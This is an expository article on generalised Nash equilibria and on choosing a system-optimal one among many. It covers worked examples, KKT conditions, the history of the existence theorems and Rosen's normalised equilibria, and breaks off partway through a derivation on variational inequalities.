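# Generalised Nash Equilibria and the Selection of a System-Optimal Equilibrium

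## What a generalised Nash equilibrium is

A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of decisions, one for each player, in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own decision. Each player's cost and the choices available to it both depend on what its rivals decide. The concept belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, and to optimisation, which supplies most of the methods for computing it. It suits situations in which several users share a limited resource. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), a survey of the field, mentions communication links, electrical transmission lines and common limits on pollution. The same model is also called an abstract economy, a pseudo-game or a coupled constraint equilibrium problem, because economists, engineers and mathematicians often worked on it without knowing of one another's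 results.

Games of this kind usually have infinitely many equilibria, which can differ considerably in who bears the burden and how well the whole system performs. Whoever designs or runs the system therefore has to choose one. The selection problem is to find the equilibrium that is best by some system-wide standard.

### From Nash's definition to the generalised one

In a game with N players, each player i chooses a decision x_i to minimise a cost θ_i. The decision is a list of real numbers, such as an hourly charging schedule for a car. The cost may depend on the player's own decision and on everyone else's, written x_-i. Players use pure strategies, meaning they do not randomise.

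The players also have complete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, took the distinction between complete and incomplete information from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Information is complete when all players fully know the rules of the game, including one another's payoff functions and available strategies. Harsanyi warned against confusing complete information with perfect information, which concerns knowledge of the moves already made. Players can have complete information without having observed one another's moves.

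*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines the ordinary equilibrium. Nash says that one combination of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first gives that player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Nash's players have finitely many pure strategies and can mix them at random. The important assumption here is that each player has their own strategy space, which the other players' choices cannot change.

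The generalised problem drops that independence. Player i now solves

min θ_i(x_i, x_-i) over x_i, subject to x_i ∈ X_i(x_-i),

where the feasible set X_i(x_-i) may change whenever a rival changes its decision. With the rivals' decisions held fixed this is an ordinary optimisation problem, and any solution of it is a best response. Write S_i(x_-i) for the set of best responses. A joint decision x* is a generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE) if x*_i belongs to S_i(x*_-i) for every player i. Spelled out, x*_i must be feasible for each player and

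θ_i(x*_i, x*_-i) ≤ θ_i(x_i, x*_-i) for every x_i ∈ X_i(x*_-i).

If no feasible set depends on the rivals, this is Nash's condition again.

The main difference from an ordinary Nash equilibrium is in the last few symbols of the inequality, which mean that a player compares its current cost only with the costs of moves that its rivals' choices leave available. A driver who arrives at a car park where the other cars already take all the power may be very unhappy with a flat battery, but this can still be an equilibrium because no feasible change by that driver alone would help.

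### Two players and one limit

Facchinei and Kanzow illustrate the definition with a game small enough to solve by hand. Each player controls one number:

- Player 1 minimises (x1 − 1)² subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1.
- Player 2 minimises (x2 − 1/2)² subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1.

In a simple example, two players draw on a single unit of a resource. Player 1 wants all of it and player 2 wants half, so together they want one and a half units. Each player's cost is the squared distance between the amount it takes and the amount it wants. Without the limit, the game would have exactly one equilibrium, (1, 1/2), because neither player's cost depends on the other's decision.

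With the limit in place, suppose player 2 has chosen x2. Player 1 may then go up to 1 − x2. If x2 ≤ 0, that ceiling is at least 1 and player 1 takes the 1 it wants. If x2 ≥ 0, the ceiling is at or below 1, and since player 1's cost falls all the way up to 1, the best it can do is to stop at the ceiling. The same reasoning applies to player 2, with 1/2 in place of 1. The best responses are therefore

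S_1(x2) = 1 if x2 ≤ 0, and 1 − x2 if x2 ≥ 0;

S_2(x1) = 1/2 if x1 ≤ 1/2, and 1 − x1 if x1 ≥ 1/2.

An equilibrium needs both to hold at once. It must use the whole resource, because if x1 + x2 were below 1, the limit would constrain neither player, and they would have chosen 1 and 1/2, which add up to more than 1. Every equilibrium therefore has the form (α, 1 − α). Player 1 is content with α as long as 1 − α ≥ 0, which means α ≤ 1. Player 2 is content with 1 − α as long as α ≥ 1/2, because for smaller α it would hold more than the half unit it wants and would take less. So the equilibria are exactly the points (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1, which form the line segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0).

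| Equilibrium | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |

Any move along the segment helps one player and hurts the other, so the players have no reason to agree on a particular point. The definition of equilibrium also gives no basis for choosing one row of the table over another.

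In this game, only the constraint links the players. More realistic models also link their costs. In the electric-vehicle game in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026), each car's cost includes a penalty for falling short of its desired battery level and an electricity price that rises with total demand. Together, the cars cannot use more than the available supply. When two identical cars share one unit, the equilibria range from a split of 0.182 and 0.818 to the reverse, so they include an equal split as well as one that gives one car more than four times as much as the other.

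### Shared constraints and convexity

The condition x1 + x2 ≤ 1 is a shared constraint: it involves several players' decisions and is the same for all of them. The definition of a GNE does not require this. Facchinei and Kanzow describe a model of broadband lines in one telephone cable, where each line uses as little power as it can while reaching a target transmission rate of its own. Interference makes the rate of each line depend on the power in all the others, so the feasible sets depend on rivals, but every line has a different constraint. (Nobody is really playing in that model. A single engineer has decided that an equilibrium would be a good way to allocate power, computes one and puts it into effect. This use of the concept is common in engineering.)

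Most of the theory needs more than sharing. It needs convexity, a property of both sets and functions. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph; when the function f has a gradient, that amounts to

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y.

Every local minimum of a convex function on a convex set is also a global minimum. A player can therefore confirm that its strategy is a best response by checking that no small feasible change lowers its cost.

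A game is jointly convex if each player's cost is convex in its own decision and there is a single closed convex set X, containing joint decisions of all the players, such that

X_i(x_-i) = { x_i : (x_i, x_-i) ∈ X }.

Each feasible set is then a slice through X. In the example, X is the half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and fixing x2 = 0.3 gives the slice x1 ≤ 0.7. If the constraints are inequalities g(x) ≤ 0, it is enough that all players have the same g and that each component of g is convex in all the decisions jointly.

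A shared constraint can be convex in each player's choice without being jointly convex. Suppose two players choose non-negative numbers subject to x1·x2 ≤ 1. With one number fixed, the other ranges over an interval, which is convex. But (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) both satisfy the constraint and their midpoint does not, so the game is not jointly convex. Facchinei and Kanzow think joint convexity is a strong assumption that in practice is likely to hold only when the shared constraints are linear. Capacity limits on the sum of the players' uses are linear, so they satisfy it.

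### Multipliers and the KKT conditions

A player's multiplier, or shadow price, for a constraint is the rate at which the player's optimal cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive this interpretation for optimisation problems in general in *Convex Optimization*. In the example, if player 2 stayed at 1 − α and the limit player 1 faces rose from 1 to 1 + u, player 1 would move to α + u and its cost would become (1 − α − u)². The slope of this cost at u = 0 is −2(1 − α), so player 1's multiplier is λ1 = 2 − 2α. The same calculation for player 2, with player 1 fixed at α, gives λ2 = 2α − 1.

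At (0.6, 0.4), for instance, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2, so relaxing the shared limit by 0.01 would save player 1 about 0.008 but player 2 only about 0.002.

Multipliers also turn the search for a best response into a system of equations and inequalities, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Let player i's constraints be g_i(x_i, x_-i) ≤ 0, and let ∇_i denote the gradient with respect to player i's own decision. The conditions for that player are

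∇_i θ_i(x) + ∇_i g_i(x) λ_i = 0,

λ_i ≥ 0, g_i(x) ≤ 0, and λ_i,k · g_i,k(x) = 0 for each constraint k.

The equation in the first line means that the player could reduce its cost further only by violating a constraint. The product condition, complementary slackness, lets a constraint have a positive multiplier only if it binds, because loosening a limit the player has not reached would not reduce its cost.

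The KKT conditions of the game stack these systems for all the players. Facchinei and Kanzow set out that every GNE satisfies them for some multipliers, provided the constraints of each player's problem are regular enough. For a convex problem, it is enough that some point satisfies all the inequalities strictly (Slater's condition). They also set out the converse for games in which each player's cost and feasible set are convex in its own decision, where any joint decision that solves the stacked system is a GNE.

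For the two-player game the system is

2(x1 − 1) + λ1 = 0,

2(x2 − 1/2) + λ2 = 0,

λ1 ≥ 0, λ2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1,

λ1(x1 + x2 − 1) = 0 and λ2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 0.

Setting x1 = α and x2 = 1 − α in the first two lines again gives λ1 = 2 − 2α and λ2 = 2α − 1. Both are non-negative exactly when 1/2 ≤ α ≤ 1, so solving the system gives the whole segment without any comparison of best responses.

It also explains why the equilibria form a segment. There are four equations for the four unknowns x1, x2, λ1 and λ2, but when the limit binds and both multipliers are positive, the two equations in the last line both reduce to x1 + x2 = 1. That leaves three equations for four unknowns, so one unknown is free to vary. Facchinei and Kanzow report a general version of this for jointly convex games. Even when the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent and every binding constraint has a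 positive multiplier, an equilibrium has other equilibria arbitrarily close to it if at least one shared constraint binds for two players. A continuum of equilibria is therefore normal when players compete for a scarce resource.

### The selection problem

Facchinei and Kanzow closed their survey by naming the choice among these equilibria as an emerging topic on which little was known. In its general form the problem is

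min φ(x) subject to x ∈ E,

where E is a set of equilibria of the game and φ is a selection function that scores each joint decision from the point of view of the whole system. What makes it awkward is the constraint. Membership of E means that every player has already solved an optimisation problem of its own, and there is seldom a formula for the set.

Minimising φ over all feasible decisions avoids this difficulty, but it is a different problem because the solution may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the operator of the resource in the example wants to minimise wear and tear, given by φ(x) = x1² + x2². The minimum over all feasible decisions is at (0, 0), where neither player uses the resource. Player 1 would abandon that decision, since moving to 1 is feasible and cuts its cost from 1 to 0. The minimum over the equilibria is at (1/2, 1/2), where φ = 1/2. Restricting the search to E can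 therefore raise the minimum of φ, which researchers often express as an efficiency ratio, but it gives a decision that self-interested players will keep to. Sometimes the restriction makes no difference. If φ is the sum of the two players' costs, both problems have the solution (3/4, 1/4), though this requires that neither player's cost involve the other's decision.

Stating a selection problem involves choosing φ, E and an algorithm. It helps to keep these choices separate, because papers that report an "optimal" equilibrium often differ in more than one of them.

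The choice of the criterion φ is a judgement about what the system should achieve. Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2022), in *Optimal selection and tracking of generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games*, suggest the distance from an efficient operating point in an electricity market, or total travel time in a network of autonomous vehicles. Hall and colleagues want φ to measure fairness, and their suggestions include the sum of all costs and the cost of the worst-off player. The choice also depends on mathematical convenience. *A Semi-Decentralized Tikhonov-based Algorithm for Optimal Generalized Nash Equilibrium Selection* (2023) requires φ to be convex, continuously differentiable and coercive, meaning that it grows without bound as its argument does.

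Hall and colleagues take E to be the set of all GNEs. Benenati and colleagues and the Tikhonov-based algorithm search only the variational equilibria, at which all players have the same multipliers for the shared constraints. An equilibrium that is optimal among these need not be optimal among all GNEs. In the example, only α = 3/4 gives a variational equilibrium, so the operator worried about wear and tear would have to accept φ = 0.625, even though φ = 0.5 at another GNE.

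Most methods for computing equilibria guarantee only that they reach some equilibrium, and which one may depend on the starting point or the order of moves. For example, the two players could start at (0, 0) and take turns choosing best responses. If player 1 goes first, it takes the whole unit, player 2 is left with nothing, and the process stops at (1, 0). If player 2 goes first, it takes half, player 1 takes the other half, and the process stops at (1/2, 1/2). These points are opposite ends of the segment. A selection algorithm has to reach a minimiser of φ over E from any starting point, usually without a description of E.

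## Existence proofs and the objection that the game cannot be played (1952 to 1983)

The generalised problem arose from a gap in the economic theory of competitive markets. In the nineteenth century Léon Walras described an economy by simultaneous equations for what consumers demand at given prices, what producers supply, and the requirement that the two match for every good. The system has as many equations as unknowns, but this does not show that it has a solution. The equation x² = −1, for example, has one unknown and no real solution. Economists nevertheless long treated the equal numbers of equations and unknowns as a sign that Walras's system had a solution.

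Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, gave two reasons for wanting to prove that an equilibrium exists. First, a model whose conditions contradict one another cannot describe any real market. Second, economists had shown that, under suitable assumptions, no change from a competitive equilibrium can make one person better off without making someone else worse off, and this result is of little use if there is no equilibrium. Abraham Wald had proved existence in the 1930s using separate models for production and exchange. Arrow and Debreu wanted a single model and weaker assumptions.

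The existence proofs relied on a fixed-point theorem. According to Debreu (1975), John von Neumann proved the underlying lemma in 1937 for a model of economic growth, Shizuo Kakutani restated it in 1941, and Nash was the first to apply it to a social equilibrium. Kenneth Arrow read Nash and saw that he could use the same proof for a whole market if he wrote the market as a game. He did so by adding a fictitious player who sets the prices.

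Düppe (2012), in *Arrow and Debreu De-Homogenized*, uses the two men's letters to reconstruct what followed. Gérard Debreu read Arrow's draft early in 1952 and objected above all to the fictitious player, which he found "artificial", but it stayed in. Debreu had a more general theorem of his own, which he proposed to publish separately in a mathematical journal, partly to keep the heavier mathematics out of an article for economists. The generalised Nash equilibrium first appeared in that paper, *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), which posed the problem for a wide class of social systems, not only for markets.

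### A market written as a game

Arrow and Debreu's game, which they called an abstract economy, has three kinds of player. Let p be the list of prices. Producer j chooses a production plan y_j, with inputs as negative numbers. Consumer i chooses a bundle of goods c_i, starts with an endowment e_i and owns a share s_ij of producer j. Excess demand is z = Σc_i − Σy_j − Σe_i. The players' problems are:

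- Producer j maximises its profit p·y_j over the plans its technology allows.
- Consumer i maximises its utility u_i(c_i) over the bundles it could physically consume, subject to p·c_i ≤ p·e_i + max{0, Σ_j s_ij p·y_j}.
- The price-setter, or "market participant", maximises p·z over non-negative prices that sum to 1.

Maximising a payoff is the same as minimising its negative, so this fits the earlier definition. The budget constraint makes it a generalised game, because a price rise can make a bundle unaffordable for a consumer. Producers' technologies and the range of possible prices never change. Each consumer has its own budget, so the constraint is not shared. It is also not jointly convex, because p·c_i multiplies one player's decision by another's. The original application of the theory is therefore outside the class of games for which most later methods work.

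The price-setter's objective ensures that an equilibrium of the game is a competitive equilibrium of the market. Consumers in the model always want more, so they spend all their income, and adding up their budgets gives p·z = 0. At an equilibrium, no other prices can give the price-setter more than 0, including prices that put all the weight on a single good, so no good can be in excess demand. Since p·z = 0, any good in excess supply must then have a price of zero.

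The term max{0, …} counts a producer's losses as zero, which keeps its owners' feasible sets non-empty. Without it, a producer might choose a loss-making plan away from equilibrium, and its owners might then be unable to afford anything. The term changes nothing at equilibrium, because a producer can always shut down and make no loss.

### The existence theorem

Facchinei and Kanzow state the theorem in a slightly simplified version by the game theorist Tatsuro Ichiishi. A generalised Nash equilibrium exists if:

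- each player i has a non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded) set K_i, and whenever its rivals choose from their own such sets, X_i(x_-i) is a non-empty, closed and convex subset of K_i;
- the map from x_-i to X_i(x_-i) is upper and lower semicontinuous;
- each cost θ_i is continuous in all the decisions and quasi-convex in the player's own.

Quasi-convexity means that, for every number c, the decisions at which the player's cost function is at most c form a convex set. This is a weaker condition than convexity, since √|x| is quasi-convex but not convex. Quasi-convexity also suits economics, where a utility function often only ranks bundles of goods. Transforming the function without changing the ranking can destroy convexity but not quasi-convexity.

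The two kinds of semicontinuity describe how a player's feasible choices change as the rivals' decisions x_-i^k converge to some x_-i. Under upper semicontinuity, if the player has a feasible choice at each step and these choices converge, their limit is feasible at x_-i, so options do not suddenly disappear at the limit. Under lower semicontinuity, every choice that is feasible at x_-i is a limit of choices that were feasible along the way, so new options do not suddenly appear there.

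Kakutani's theorem concerns a map S that assigns to each point x of a non-empty, compact and convex set K a non-empty, convex subset S(x) of K. The graph of S is closed if y is in S(x) whenever x^k → x, y^k → y and each y^k is in S(x^k). If the graph is closed, some point x in K satisfies x ∈ S(x).

To apply it, take K to be the product of the sets K_i and S(x) the product of the players' best-response sets S_i(x_-i). A fixed point of S is a joint decision in which every player chooses a best response, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The remaining step is to check the conditions on S.

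Best responses exist because a continuous cost has a minimum on a non-empty compact set. They are the feasible decisions whose cost is no more than that minimum, and they form a convex set because the cost is quasi-convex.

To show that the best-response map has a closed graph, suppose x^k → x and player i has best responses y_i^k to x_-i^k that converge to y_i. By upper semicontinuity, y_i is feasible at x_-i. If it were not a best response, some feasible ŷ_i would cost strictly less. By lower semicontinuity, there are decisions ŷ_i^k, feasible at x_-i^k, that converge to ŷ_i. Costs are continuous, so for large enough k, ŷ_i^k costs less than y_i^k, which contradicts y_i^k being a best response. Hence y_i is a best response, the graph is closed, and an equilibrium exists.

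Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, identify this use of lower semicontinuity as the new part of Debreu's argument. The rest follows Nash closely. Debreu's proof, like Nash's, gives no method for finding an equilibrium and does not indicate how many there are.

### A game with no equilibrium

A small game shows why the theorem needs lower semicontinuity. Player 1 chooses x1 in [0, 1] and minimises (x1 − 1 + x2)², so its best response is x1 = 1 − x2. Player 2 minimises x2, which can be anything in [0, 1] if x1 = 0 but must be 1 if x1 is positive. Every feasible set is convex and compact, and both costs are continuous and convex.

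There are two cases:

- If x1 = 0, player 2 chooses 0. Player 1's best response to 0 is 1, so it would leave x1 = 0.
- If x1 > 0, player 2 has to choose 1. Player 1's best response to 1 is 0, so it would leave any positive x1.

No joint decision is an equilibrium. Player 2's feasible set is upper semicontinuous in x1, because x2 = 1, the only choice when x1 is positive, is still available at x1 = 0. It is not lower semicontinuous, because x2 = 0 is feasible at x1 = 0, but neither it nor any choice near it is feasible when x1 is positive.

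Smoothing out the jump restores the equilibrium. Suppose player 2 must choose at least the smaller of m·x1 and 1, where m is positive. It will choose exactly that minimum, and solving x1 = 1 − m·x1 gives the equilibrium (1/(m+1), m/(m+1)). For m = 9 this is (0.1, 0.9), and for m = 99 it is (0.01, 0.99). As m grows, the equilibria approach (0, 1). That point is not an equilibrium of the original game, because player 2 has no obligation when x1 = 0 and would choose 0.

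An equilibrium can also fail to exist without upper semicontinuity. Suppose player 2 prefers large x2 and the rule is reversed, so that player 2 must choose 0 if x1 = 0 and may choose anything in [0, 1] otherwise. Player 1's best responses are the same as before, and again there is no equilibrium.

### Free goods and missing decisions

The same kind of jump occurs in markets when a price reaches zero. Suppose a consumer owns one unit of bread and no wine, in an economy where nobody can consume more than two units of either. Bread costs p and wine costs 1 − p. As long as p is positive, the consumer can afford at most one unit of bread, because they have only bread to sell. At p = 0, bread is free and they can take two units. If they also own a tenth of a unit of wine, the jump disappears, because they can sell the wine and afford two units of bread at any price up to 1/11.

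Arrow and Debreu both made mistakes on this point. According to Düppe, Debreu's first letter pointed out an error in Arrow's draft about what happens at zero prices. Arrow conceded it and found a very similar error in Debreu's paper, which needed strictly positive endowments. In the published article, Arrow and Debreu prove that a consumer's budget set varies continuously wherever their endowment is worth more than the cheapest bundle they could live on. To ensure this, they assume that everyone could live off their initial stock and still have some of every good left to sell. They call this assumption "clearly unrealistic". Their second theorem instead assumes that everyone can supply some kind of labour that is always productive, but it requires further assumptions and a longer proof.

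Of the other conditions, convexity can be partly relaxed, and Debreu's 1952 theorem already allowed some non-convex sets. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2025) replaces convexity with a weaker topological condition, which covers a game where one player's best responses form a star shape, but it still requires feasible sets to be both upper and lower semicontinuous. Without compactness, an equilibrium may not exist, even if each player's cost is strongly convex in their own decision. In an example from Facchinei and Kanzow, two players can choose any real numbers x and y, with costs x²/2 − xy and y²/2 − (x + 1)y. The best responses are x = y and y = x + 1, which cannot both hold.

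The theorem as stated requires that feasible sets never be empty, which excludes one of the simplest capacity limits. Suppose three cars share one unit of power and each can draw between 0 and 1. If two of them draw a full unit each, the third has no feasible decision, not even zero, because the total is already 2. Rosen avoided this problem for shared convex constraints in the 1965 paper that also contains his uniqueness theorem. He worked directly on the common feasible set, where such combinations never arise. Blagojević and Schütte, however, treat non-empty feasible sets as a minimum condition, without which an abstract economy "cannot be played".

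### Whether an abstract economy is a game

Ichiishi doubted that anyone could play an abstract economy, even when every feasible set is non-empty. Facchinei and Kanzow quote the objection from his 1983 textbook. Player j must know the other players' strategies to know which strategies it may choose, but the others must also know j's strategy to know which ones they may choose. Ichiishi concluded that an abstract economy is a "pseudo-game", useful "only as a mathematical tool to establish existence theorems".

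Part of this objection applies to any game, since players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium also have to anticipate each other to choose well. But a wrong guess in an ordinary game still leads to a possible outcome. Two drivers who keep to different sides of the road may crash, and the game assigns a payoff to the crash. In the two-player resource game, a wrong guess can lead to choices that cannot both be carried out. Player 1 may take 1 in the belief that player 2 will take nothing, while player 2 takes 1/2. This outcome is impossible because they would take 1.5 units in total and only one unit exists, yet the cost functions assign it a cost of zero for both players.

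Knowing the full set of equilibria would not help the players. If player 1 expects the equilibrium (1, 0) and chooses 1, while player 2 expects (1/2, 1/2) and chooses 1/2, their choices again total 1.5 units. Their choices are sure to be feasible only if they expect the same equilibrium, so the large number of equilibria makes Ichiishi's problem worse.

Some game theorists never accepted the distinction. Peleg and Sudhölter (1997), in *An Axiomatization of Nash Equilibria in Economic Situations*, call abstract economies "essentially strategic games" and give their equilibria an axiomatic basis. They consider rules that assign a set of solutions to each game that meets conditions like those of the existence theorem. They require that every game have a solution, that every solution of a one-player game be an optimal decision for that player, and that the rule be consistent. Consistency means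 that if some players announce their part of a solution and leave, the rest of it is a solution for those who stay. The only rule with all three properties is the one that returns every equilibrium.

Their theorem shows that the concept has the same logical footing as Nash's, for which they prove a parallel result. It does not explain how players who move at the same time avoid an impossible outcome. It also implies that a selection rule that always picks some equilibria but sometimes leaves others out must be inconsistent in some game.

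Facchinei and Kanzow accept that we cannot expect players who choose simultaneously to satisfy the constraints by luck. They still think Ichiishi's view is too narrow, because the model can describe and explain behaviour, a designer can use it to set rules or taxes, and there may be mechanisms that make the players' choices compatible.

The case for design is the strongest. If an engineer computes an equilibrium and announces it, each user knows what the others will take and therefore knows its own feasible set, so the circularity Ichiishi described does not arise. This refutes his conclusion that the concept serves only to prove theorems. His premise still holds, because the definition does not specify what happens when simultaneous choices break a constraint.

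The model has weaker support as a description of behaviour. It can explain why players stay in an equilibrium once they reach it, because each can then see what the others are doing, but it does not explain how they reach it. After 1954 Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and others tried to show that market forces lead to equilibrium, but according to Düppe they met one counterexample after another.

Mechanisms can enforce the constraint, but they also change the game. Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate Debreu's idea with a supermarket shopper whose budget depends on her employer's decisions and on market prices, and who can read the price tags before choosing. In the resource game, suppose the two players submit requests between 0 and 1, and a controller scales both down in proportion whenever they add up to more than 1. Player 1 always gains by asking for more, so it requests 1. Player 2 wants half the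 resource and can now get it only by requesting 1 as well. The new game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player gets 1/2. Under a first-come, first-served rule, player 1 would have received the whole unit if it had arrived first. Whoever installs the proportional rule therefore selects one of the original equilibria, the worst one for player 1.

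## Normalised equilibria and variational inequalities (1965 to 2007)

The proportional rule picks an equilibrium as a side effect of how it rations the resource. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, offered a systematic way to single one out. He studied jointly convex games with a common feasible set X, and his players maximise concave payoffs instead of minimising convex costs. Rosen gave each player i a fixed positive weight r_i and looked for a GNE whose multipliers satisfy

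r_1 λ_1 = r_2 λ_2 = … = r_N λ_N

for every shared constraint. Such a point is a normalised equilibrium for the weights r. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the condition unchanged. A player's shadow price is inversely proportional to its weight, so if player 2 has twice the weight of player 1, it faces half the price.

### Existence and uniqueness for given weights

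Shikhman (2022), in *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria*, sets out the existence proof in modern notation. Suppose that X is bounded and that some point satisfies all the constraints strictly. For each joint decision x, find the joint decisions y in X that minimise

ρ(x, y) = Σ r_i θ_i(y_i, x_-i).

Each term is player i's cost when it switches to y_i while its rivals stay at x. For each x, the minimisers of ρ(x, ·) over X form a non-empty convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives a point x̄ that minimises ρ(x̄, ·) over X. The proof is easier than Debreu's because X is fixed, so there is no need to check how feasible sets vary.

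Minimising ρ(x̄, ·) is a single optimisation problem, so it has a single list of multipliers Λ. If the shared constraints are g(x) ≤ 0, its KKT conditions include

r_i ∇_i θ_i(x̄) + ∇_i g(x̄) Λ = 0 for every player i.

Dividing by r_i gives player i's KKT condition with λ_i = Λ/r_i. Hence x̄ is a GNE, and r_i λ_i equals Λ for every player. Reversing these steps shows that every normalised equilibrium for r minimises ρ in this way. Calderón (2023), in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, shows that Rosen's existence theorem already follows from Arrow and Debreu's. The weights and the uniqueness theorem are the more original parts of Rosen's paper.

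For uniqueness, let F_r(x) be the vector that stacks the weighted gradients r_i ∇_i θ_i(x). Rosen's condition, written for costs, is

(F_r(x) − F_r(y))·(x − y) > 0 for all distinct x and y in X.

He called this condition diagonal strict concavity, because the inequality is reversed for payoffs. If it holds for the weights r, the game has exactly one normalised equilibrium for r. At a normalised equilibrium x, no small move within X lowers ρ(x, ·), so F_r(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X. If y were a second normalised equilibrium for the same weights, F_r(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0 would also hold. Adding the two inequalities gives (F_r(x) − F_r(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition.

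In practice, one checks the condition by adding the Jacobian of F_r, the matrix of its partial derivatives, to its transpose. The condition holds if the sum is positive definite throughout X. This test can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) gives an example in which two players bid for shares of a resource. Each receives a share equal to its fraction of the total bids and pays what it bid. In the only equilibrium, both players bid 1/4, but the test fails for every choice of weights. When player 2 bids nothing, player 1 receives the whole resource for any positive bid, so the second derivative of its payoff is zero and the matrix cannot be positive definite.

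### Variational inequalities

The inequality F_r(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 in the uniqueness proof is an example of a variational inequality (VI). The idea is easiest to see with a single player who minimises a convex function f over a convex set X. A feasible point x is optimal exactly when

∇f(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

The left-hand side is the rate at which f changes as the player starts to move from x towards y, so the condition means that the cost does not fall in any feasible direction. In the two-player resource game, suppose player 2 holds 0.3. Player 1 then minimises (x1 − 1)² subject to x1 ≤ 0.7. At 0.7 the derivative is −0.6, and y − 0.7 is never positive for a feasible y, so their product is never negative and 0.7 is optimal.

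A VI has the same form but allows any map F in place of the gradient. It is the problem of finding x in X such that

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

This extra freedom is needed for games, where F is the pseudogradient, which stacks each player's gradient of its own cost, ∇_i θ_i(x). Suppose two players have the costs x1²/2 + x1x2 and x2²/2 − x1x2. Then F(x) = (x1 + x2, x2 − x1). If F were the gradient of some function f, the derivative of its first component with respect to x2 would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to x1, since both would be the mixed second derivative of f. These derivatives are 1 and −1, so no such f exists. The players are therefore not jointly minimising anything in the usual sense, but the VI is still well defined.

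When no player's feasible set depends on its rivals, and costs are convex, the solutions of the VI are exactly the Nash equilibria. In a generalised game the feasible sets move. Let X(x) be the product of the sets X_i(x_-i), that is, all combinations of choices that the players could make separately if each took its rivals' current decisions as fixed. A GNE is then a point x in X(x) such that

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X(x).

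This is a quasi-variational inequality (QVI), in which the set of alternatives depends on the solution itself. Changing only player i's part of y gives the optimality condition for player i, and adding these conditions for all players gives the QVI. Facchinei and Kanzow credit this 1974 observation to Alain Bensoussan. The equivalence requires each player's cost and feasible set to be convex in the player's own decision. The constraints need not be shared, so it covers games like the one about broadband lines, where every player has its own constraint.

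However, QVIs are much harder to solve than VIs. A typical VI algorithm takes a trial step and projects back onto X, but in a QVI the set to project onto changes with every step. Facchinei and Kanzow describe the theory of QVIs as far less advanced than that of VIs, and say that solving QVIs numerically is still very difficult.

### From the quasi-variational to the variational inequality

A theorem in Patrick Harker's *Generalized Nash games and quasi-variational inequalities* (1991) gives conditions under which solving a VI is enough to solve the QVI. It requires a fixed convex set A such that, for every x in A, the set X(x) contains x and lies inside A. Any solution x of the VI over A then also solves the QVI, because the VI's inequality holds for every point of A and therefore for every point of X(x).

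No such set exists for the two-player resource game. Both players can always reduce their use, so A would have to contain a point where some of the resource is left over. From there, each player could separately claim the whole remainder. A would therefore also contain the point where both do so, which is infeasible because their total use exceeds the limit. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *Revisiting Generalized Nash Games and Variational Inequalities*, showed that Harker's conditions, applied in the natural way, are impossible to satisfy in most settings.

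They also found an indirect way to apply the theorem to all games with shared constraints. This is possible because X(x) can be replaced with a smaller set, which consists of all weighted averages of the feasible points that can be reached from x when only one player moves. The new set gives the same equilibria, because an inequality that is linear in y holds for the averages whenever it holds for the points. If X is convex, the set also lies inside X, so A = X meets Harker's conditions.

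Facchinei, Fischer and Piccialli (2007), in *On generalized Nash games and variational inequalities*, showed that for a large class of games a GNE can be found by solving a VI, and analysed which equilibria this method finds. For jointly convex games with continuously differentiable costs, the proof that this works takes only a few lines.

Let x solve the VI of F over the common feasible set X. Take any player i and any alternative y_i in X_i(x_-i). The joint decision y = (y_i, x_-i) belongs to X and differs from x only in player i's part, so the VI gives

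∇_i θ_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0.

Because θ_i is convex in player i's own decision,

θ_i(y_i, x_-i) ≥ θ_i(x) + ∇_i θ_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ θ_i(x).

Player i cannot lower its cost by switching to y_i. Since this holds for every player and every feasible alternative, x is a GNE. A GNE that solves the VI is called a variational equilibrium, or v-GNE.

The converse fails because the VI also compares x with decisions in which several players move at once. Facchinei and Kanzow describe variational equilibria as "more socially stable" for this reason. This stability is limited, though. The VI adds up the effects of each player's move on that player's own cost, so a joint move that helps one player and hurts another by at least as much does not rule out x as a variational equilibrium. The sum also leaves out the effect of each player's move on its rivals' costs.

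### Equal multipliers

The v-GNEs are exactly the GNEs at which all players have the same multipliers for the shared constraints. To prove this, suppose X consists of the points with g(x) ≤ 0, where each component of g is convex and differentiable and some point satisfies all the constraints strictly. Fix x and consider the problem

min F(x)·y over y, subject to g(y) ≤ 0.

The objective is linear in y, since F(x) is now a constant vector. The VI holds at x exactly when y = x solves this problem, which is the case exactly when some λ satisfies

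F(x) + ∇g(x) λ = 0,

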